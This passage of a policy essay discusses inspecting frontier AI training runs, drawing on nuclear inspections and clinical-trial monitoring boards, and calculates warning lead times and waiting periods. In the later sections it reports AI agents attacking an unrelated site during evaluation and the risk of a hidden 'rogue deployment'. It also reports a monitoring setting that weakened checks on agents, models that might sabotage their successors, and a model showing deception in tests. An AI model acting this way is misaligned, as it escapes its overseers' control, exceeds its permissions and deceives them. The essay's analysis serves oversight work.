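How often inspections would be needed depends on the danger. Shavit's hidden run on 29,000 chips needs 100 days to reach 10^26 operations, so monthly inspections would have at least three chances to find it. A thief who steals a finished model can use it almost immediately, so no inspection schedule would help. The hardest case is a model that gains an ability during training, because researchers don't have a table of how long that takes. Physicists could calculate conversion times from the fixed properties of uranium and plutonium, but the time a model takes to gain an ability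 can change as training methods improve.

Nuclear material is also easier to count than model checkpoints. If a country removes 8 kilograms of plutonium, its stock is 8 kilograms short, but a developer or thief can copy a checkpoint and leave the original in place. Chips are more like plutonium, since a chip at a secret site can't also be at the declared one.

The IAEA's inspectors have much less freedom than the NRC's. Charnock and colleagues explain that they can routinely visit only agreed points at declared sites, and that the country may send its own people with them. The country can also object to individual inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. These limits help persuade governments to accept inspections, but they also leave places where a country could hide activities from inspectors.

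Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq worked on uranium enrichment at undeclared sites while inspectors visited its declared ones. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also began a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. The war stopped the work. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places in the countries that accept it. Iraq's case supports Baker and colleagues' argument that, for AI, checking declared computing is not enough.

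In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. The usual objection, that software is much easier to copy and hide than uranium, is strong for tracking finished models but weaker for tracking frontier training runs, which still need tens of thousands of chips.

### The boards that watch clinical trials

In a large drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors normally know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. A data monitoring board, a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the company running the trial, sees the results for patients on the drug and on the placebo while the trial is still going on. It can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is killing people, or saving so many that it would be wrong to keep giving others a placebo. The company usually makes the final decision, but it would need a very good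 reason to ignore the board.

The monitoring board in a medical trial sees figures that the company's own trial staff do not. At an AI company, the engineers see everything first, and outsiders see only what the company gives them. A monitoring board for a training run could still be independent, but it could not be the only group that knows the results.

### Why looking more often causes false alarms

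A board that keeps checking the data will sometimes see an effect that isn't there. Statisticians measure the difference between two groups with z, the difference divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce). If the drug does nothing, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers often treat a result beyond those limits as real.

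That 5% applies to a single look. Each further look gives chance another opportunity to push z over the line. If a board looked five times at completely separate sets of patients, the probability of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.95^5 = 0.226, or about 23%

In a trial, each look includes the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to resemble each other and the probability is lower, about 14%. A board that used the ordinary limit at every look would still be wrong nearly three times as often as it intended.

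The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979. The board decides in advance how many times it will look and sets a very high bar at first, which comes down as the data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks and a total false-alarm rate of 5%, the board stops at look k if z is at least this far from zero:

boundary = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Share of the data available | Boundary for z | Chance of a result this extreme at this look if the drug does nothing |
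|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

At the board's first look at the data, only a very large effect would stop the trial. By the last look, the threshold is almost as low as if the board had never looked before, so the early looks make it only slightly harder to show an effect.

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial used boundaries of this kind. Its 3,837 participants, who had all survived a heart attack, received either propranolol or a placebo, and its board planned to review the data seven times. At the second review, in October 1979, z was 2.24. That was enough to stop under the ordinary limit, but the boundary for that review was 3.86, so the trial continued. At the sixth review, in October 1981, z was 2.82 and the boundary had fallen to 2.23, so the board recommended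 stopping the trial nine months early. In the final results, 7.2% of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on the placebo.

The 1979 signal that the drug worked turned out to be real, and the two years of caution harmed patients on the placebo. But the board could not have known then that the signal was real, and a rule of stopping at every such signal would also stop many trials of drugs that don't work.

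Monitoring boards often need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In December 2006 the board watching a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib reported that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer ended the trial within a day.

### Stopping rules for a training run

Suppose outsiders test the example model for 20 dangerous abilities at each of five monthly checkpoints, from 30 March to 28 July. They raise an alarm whenever the model seems better than its predecessor at the 5% significance level. Even if the model is no better at any of the abilities, these 100 comparisons should produce about five false alarms. Officials would soon learn to ignore the alarms, much as the staff at Davis-Besse got used to cleaning the air coolers.

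O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries would be the wrong solution. They require stronger evidence early in a trial because it has few patients at that point. Testers can ask a checkpoint as many questions as their resources allow, so the evidence on 30 March can be as good as the evidence in July. The model also changes between tests, whereas a drug stays the same. Requiring stronger evidence early would delay the warnings that officials most want.

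It would be simpler to use the same, stricter threshold every month. If each test uses new questions, a false-alarm rate of about 1% per test keeps the chance of any false alarm for one ability over five months at about 5%. Before telling anyone to stop the run, the testers could also recheck a surprising result the same week with new questions, which a medical board usually can't do.

Choosing what to measure is the harder problem. A heart trial can count deaths, and everyone agrees on what a death is. An AI developer and its evaluators might argue for weeks about whether a model that breaks into a practice network could also break into a bank. They also have no control group, though the model's predecessor can partly serve as one.

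That is a good reason to settle what a score means before the run begins. On 1 March the developer and the evaluators could write down which exercises they will use, what score would worry them and what the company will do if the model reaches it. They might agree that if an unfinished model completes half of a set of network intrusions, the company will keep it off internal systems until the evaluators have repeated the test. The company could still break its promise, but it could not credibly claim in June that the score had never meant very much. The monitoring board is the easiest of these arrangements to copy because it requires no new law or technology.

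### Can AI borrow the rest?

Several researchers have argued that AI oversight should draw on the experience of older industries. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories. They propose four levels of assurance, from roughly the best of current practice up to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company, but admit that the top two are not yet feasible. Charnock and colleagues cite this proposal, along with work by Werbach and Conti-Brown and by Wills, but object that none of it explains what inspectors inside an AI company would do.

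Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. That would have helped at Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy kept its reputation as a good performer until the day it found the hole. But they worry that AI audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and the nuclear and banking cases suggest they are right to worry.

The biggest difference is that a nuclear reactor needs a licence to run, whereas an AI developer needs none to begin a training run. A reactor's owner therefore cannot send inspectors away when an inspection becomes awkward. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer that lets evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that others avoid by refusing, so voluntary access may also put the more open companies at a disadvantage. Requiring every large developer to admit inspectors would remove that disadvantage,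 even if governments never license the training itself.

A shortage of people is a more immediate obstacle, though perhaps more because of the expertise and independence the job requires than the number of posts. Applying the NRC's staffing rule to ten frontier developers would require only 20 to 30 resident inspectors, and METR already has six people at Anthropic. But the NRC's residents have to pass an examination before a board of at least three people, take refresher training every three years on the type of reactor they inspect, and can call on specialists elsewhere in the agency. AI has no such examination, and most AI specialists work for the companies the residents would inspect.

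One skilled person can still achieve a lot. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and found that changing one setting could make the agents' activity much less likely to be checked. METR thought an outsider would have had little chance of spotting this. An inspectorate would need people who can find such flaws, and others who can tell from a resident inspector's report when something odd is a sign of serious trouble. At Davis-Besse the resident inspectors' observations never reached a specialist who might have recognised the danger.

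## Would a warning from inside a run come early enough to act on?

An inspector who recognises a danger still has to report it, and someone with the power to act has to decide what to do. The time left after that is the lead time:

lead time = date of possible harm − (date of the signal + reporting delay + decision delay)

The signal is the first evidence that the model has a dangerous ability. The reporting delay lasts from the signal until someone who can act hears about it, and the decision delay lasts from then until they decide what to do. If the lead time is negative, the harm could come before they decide.

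In the example run, the signal comes on 16 June, when the developer's tests show that the model is unexpectedly good at breaking into computer networks. Suppose harm could begin at any of three points. On 23 June, 7 days after the signal, the model might get out of a practice exercise during post-training and attack a real system. On 1 July, 15 days after the signal, staff start using an early version as an agent. On 7 September, 83 days after the signal, customers get the finished model.

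How much of that time is left depends on the delays. The following are assumptions, though two have some basis in practice:

- Quarterly answers reach officials on 14 August, following the calendar BIS proposed in 2024.
- Outsiders receive a checkpoint every 30 days and take 10 working days, or two weeks, to test it. METR (2026) had that long with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.
- Evaluators on site take three days to repeat the developer's test and write to the government.
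- Officials take two weeks to decide, which is a guess and perhaps an optimistic one.
- The company takes two days, because it agreed before the run what result would make it act.

| Arrangement | Signal | Report | Decision | Lead time for harm on 23 June | For harm on 1 July | For harm on 7 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly answers to officials | 16 June | 14 August | 28 August | −66 days | −58 days | 10 days |
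| Monthly checkpoint tests, officials decide | 28 June | 12 July | 26 July | −33 days | −25 days | 43 days |
| Evaluators on site, officials decide | 16 June | 19 June | 3 July | −10 days | −2 days | 66 days |
| Evaluators on site, company decides | 16 June | 16 June | 18 June | 5 days | 13 days | 81 days |

With quarterly answers, officials who take 14 days to decide have ten days left before release, and they have none if they take 24. The quarterly summaries that California law already requires would come even later. The first one to cover the July use is due on 30 September, so a decision two weeks later would come 37 days after release.

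These delays depend partly on where 16 June falls in each schedule. If an ability is equally likely to appear on any day, the average time from signal to decision is about 60 days with quarterly answers, 43 with monthly tests and 17 with evaluators who report to officials. Faster testing would shorten the monthly scheme's delay a little, but about a third of that delay is spent waiting for the next checkpoint.

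Only the company's own decision comes before both of the earlier dates. Officials who heard from the evaluators on 19 June would have to decide within four days to act before 23 June, and within 12 days to act before staff start using the model. The FRONTIER Act would give them the power to suspend the run, but they would have to act far faster than governments usually do.

### Harm before release

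During an internal evaluation in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

METR, an outside evaluator, had already raised a similar concern about ordinary internal use. After studying four companies' internal models, it concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without people knowing. An official who counted down to the release date in the example would therefore overestimate the time left by 68 days.

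Internal use can also do harm more slowly. If a model helps to design its successor, it could introduce flaws that nobody notices, or speed up the work so much that safety testing falls behind. Such harm has no obvious date to put into the formula. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation. To measure lead time, outsiders would need to know when most employees got access, which companies don't usually announce.

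A dangerous ability can also appear after staff have started using the model. In the example, reinforcement learning continues until 7 August. If the hacking skill appeared on 20 July, staff would already have been using the model for 19 days. Officials would decide on 6 August with evaluators on site, or on 25 August with monthly tests. Either date would be early enough to act before the release, but too late to stop the model from gaining access to internal systems.

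Nobody can detect an ability that doesn't exist yet, so an earlier warning has to come from a forecast, and forecasts of hacking skill are still unreliable. A reliable one would be very useful. If testers had fine-tuned the 29 May checkpoint and predicted the skill, officials could have decided by 26 June, which is too late for 23 June but five days before staff started using the model.

### What governments could do with early notice

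Officials can start preparing for a model before they know exactly what it will be able to do. A notice on 15 October, as BIS proposed, would come 259 days before first internal use and 327 days before release. The notice wouldn't describe the model's hacking ability, but a model trained with that much compute will probably be better at hacking than the last one.

In that time a government could recruit testers, agree on terms of access and warn the operators of hospitals, banks and power grids to fix their software. These jobs take months. Anthropic alone has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). A hospital group with a few engineers could not do similar work in the ten days that quarterly answers leave before release.

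This seems to me the best argument for mid-run visibility, because it works even if officials never stop a run.

It also has support inside the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, argues that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the tools for slowing the whole frontier do not yet exist. A comment published with the statement adds that people have to build such tools before they need them.

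The AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI might develop, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could already require companies to slow down with little set-up, though preparation would make this work better and cost less.

### Slow decisions and false alarms

Officials can act forcefully once a model is on sale. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to the newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Everyone can see a product on sale, but to stop an unfinished model, officials would have to act on a test result that few people had seen and that the company might dispute.

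Warnings would also sometimes be wrong. Suppose one run in ten produces a dangerous ability, and the tests catch it 90% of the time but also raise an alarm in 10% of harmless runs. Out of 100 runs, the tests would raise nine correct alarms and nine false ones. Each false alarm would make engineers argue harder against the next alarm.

The cost of acting on a false warning depends on the action taken. At the chip prices used earlier, leaving the example cluster idle for 45 days, the length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, would waste $162 million to $324 million. The actual loss would be smaller because the company would give the chips other work. Keeping the model off internal systems for two weeks while testers repeat the result would cost far less and would cover the most urgent danger in the example. A weak signal can therefore be enough to justify restricting internal use,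 even when it is far from enough to justify stopping a run.

### AI research is speeding up

The example run follows the timetable of models from 2023 to early 2025, and progress has sped up since. METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before rests partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, scores on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

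That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may make the later increase look bigger. The evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers and weaker for open-ended work.

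METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders would have struggled to see this from released models alone. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. That argument fails once the unreleased models are included. In this case, internal information provided a warning that was not available from release dates.

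The faster progress is, the further a company advances during any delay in reporting. At twice the old pace, the 59 days between the signal on 16 June and the quarterly answers on 14 August would contain as much progress as 118 days did before. At the low and high ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, they would contain 77 or 177 days' worth. These figures describe a company's progress across many models, not how quickly one model improves during training, but they show how quickly a report could become out of date.

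Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, expects the pace to keep rising. Her argument starts from the premise that a model's capabilities depend on training compute and on the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress, for a total of two. To double the total to four without faster growth in compute, efficiency would have to contribute three units, so it would have to improve three times as fast. If efficiency already contributed two thirds of the progress, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

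Improving efficiency takes chips for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, making discoveries two to three times as fast on the same chips takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about 12 times faster. That is consistent with Cotra's estimate, though METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

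In Cotra's naive extrapolation, better models then speed up the research again, leading to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. This result depends heavily on the assumption about labour and experiments. Even a much smaller speed-up would leave governments less time between generations of models than the reporting schedules of 2024 were designed for.

### A warning that arrived late

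The example can be compared with a real threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, for AI that dramatically speeds up research. As Cotra summarises it, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference.

In METR's view, Anthropic's 15 July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in an investor filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Later that month, it said it did meet that threshold. On 30 November, 138 days after 15 July, it announced a waiting period before using new models for some kinds of research.

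The delay is discouraging because METR had unusually good access during this period. There had also been an earlier delay. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the research section in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anyone relying on the report would have waited more than two months for that correction.

### Buying time

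If warnings come too late, a government or company can try to delay the harm instead. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to improve alignment. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

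The most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

In the example, training ends on 7 August. A 14-day wait would last until 21 August, a week before officials make a decision based on the quarterly answers. A 60-day wait would last until 6 October, 39 days after that decision, and a 90-day wait until 5 November. Even slow reports could therefore be useful if the wait were long enough. But Anthropic's commitment covers only internal use for research aimed at making future models more capable. The model could still work on company systems, so the wait would do little about a break-in. The commitment also counts from the end of training, so it is unclear whether it covers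 early versions that staff use in July.

Anthropic also postponed its next pretraining run to allow more time for security and alignment work. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

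Postponing the start of a run does not add lead time between a warning signal and possible harm. If the example developer started six weeks later, the signal and all three dates of possible harm would also come six weeks later, and only governments that already knew about the run would gain time to prepare. A waiting period after training can add lead time because it delays the model's use without delaying the tests.

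The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures, and Lifland (2026) gives the median delays in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model separately for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their figures do not independently confirm Lifland's.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
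|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, by contrast, will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The company's other research continues during the delay, so the run can presumably start in January with better methods. All these estimates have wide uncertainty, and the one for the longer wait is based on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

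In September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, showing more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The warning from internal tests therefore came early enough to stop a release, but it came from the company's own staff. Withholding a model from customers also does not by itself prevent harm from internal use.

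### Is the extra time enough?

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic and that many of the critics thought they did too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerously capable AI, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

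Gould and Bostock similarly object that during the longer wait, researchers would keep working with the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. The proposals would therefore fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

Lifland considers the longer wait promising but wants it extended. He and Amodei disagree more about how much time safety research needs. Lifland and his colleagues think it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small, much longer than the American lead over China, so they want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Amodei thinks a year or two of alignment work would be enough, and he considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A wait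 of a few months is a useful start if Amodei's estimate is right, but a small part of what the world needs if Lifland's is.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving so much to the companies. He argues that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid Anthropic employees will eventually want jobs there. This matters for the lead-time calculation because on-site evaluators gave the longest warnings in the example only if they reported the result at once. An evaluator who spent three weeks looking for a less alarming interpretation would lose most of that advantage over monthly tests.

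People also disagree about what should trigger a slowdown. Amodei wants the government to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. That requires someone to measure the capability in time and persuade others of what it means. The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which auditors could check without first agreeing that a particular model was dangerous.

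Once AI can fully automate software engineering, one version would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. A company with a million chips would have 50,000 left for making its models more capable. The example's pretraining would occupy all of those chips for 200 days, leaving none for experiments. The limit would also slow harmless research, but it would already be in force when a dangerous ability appeared.
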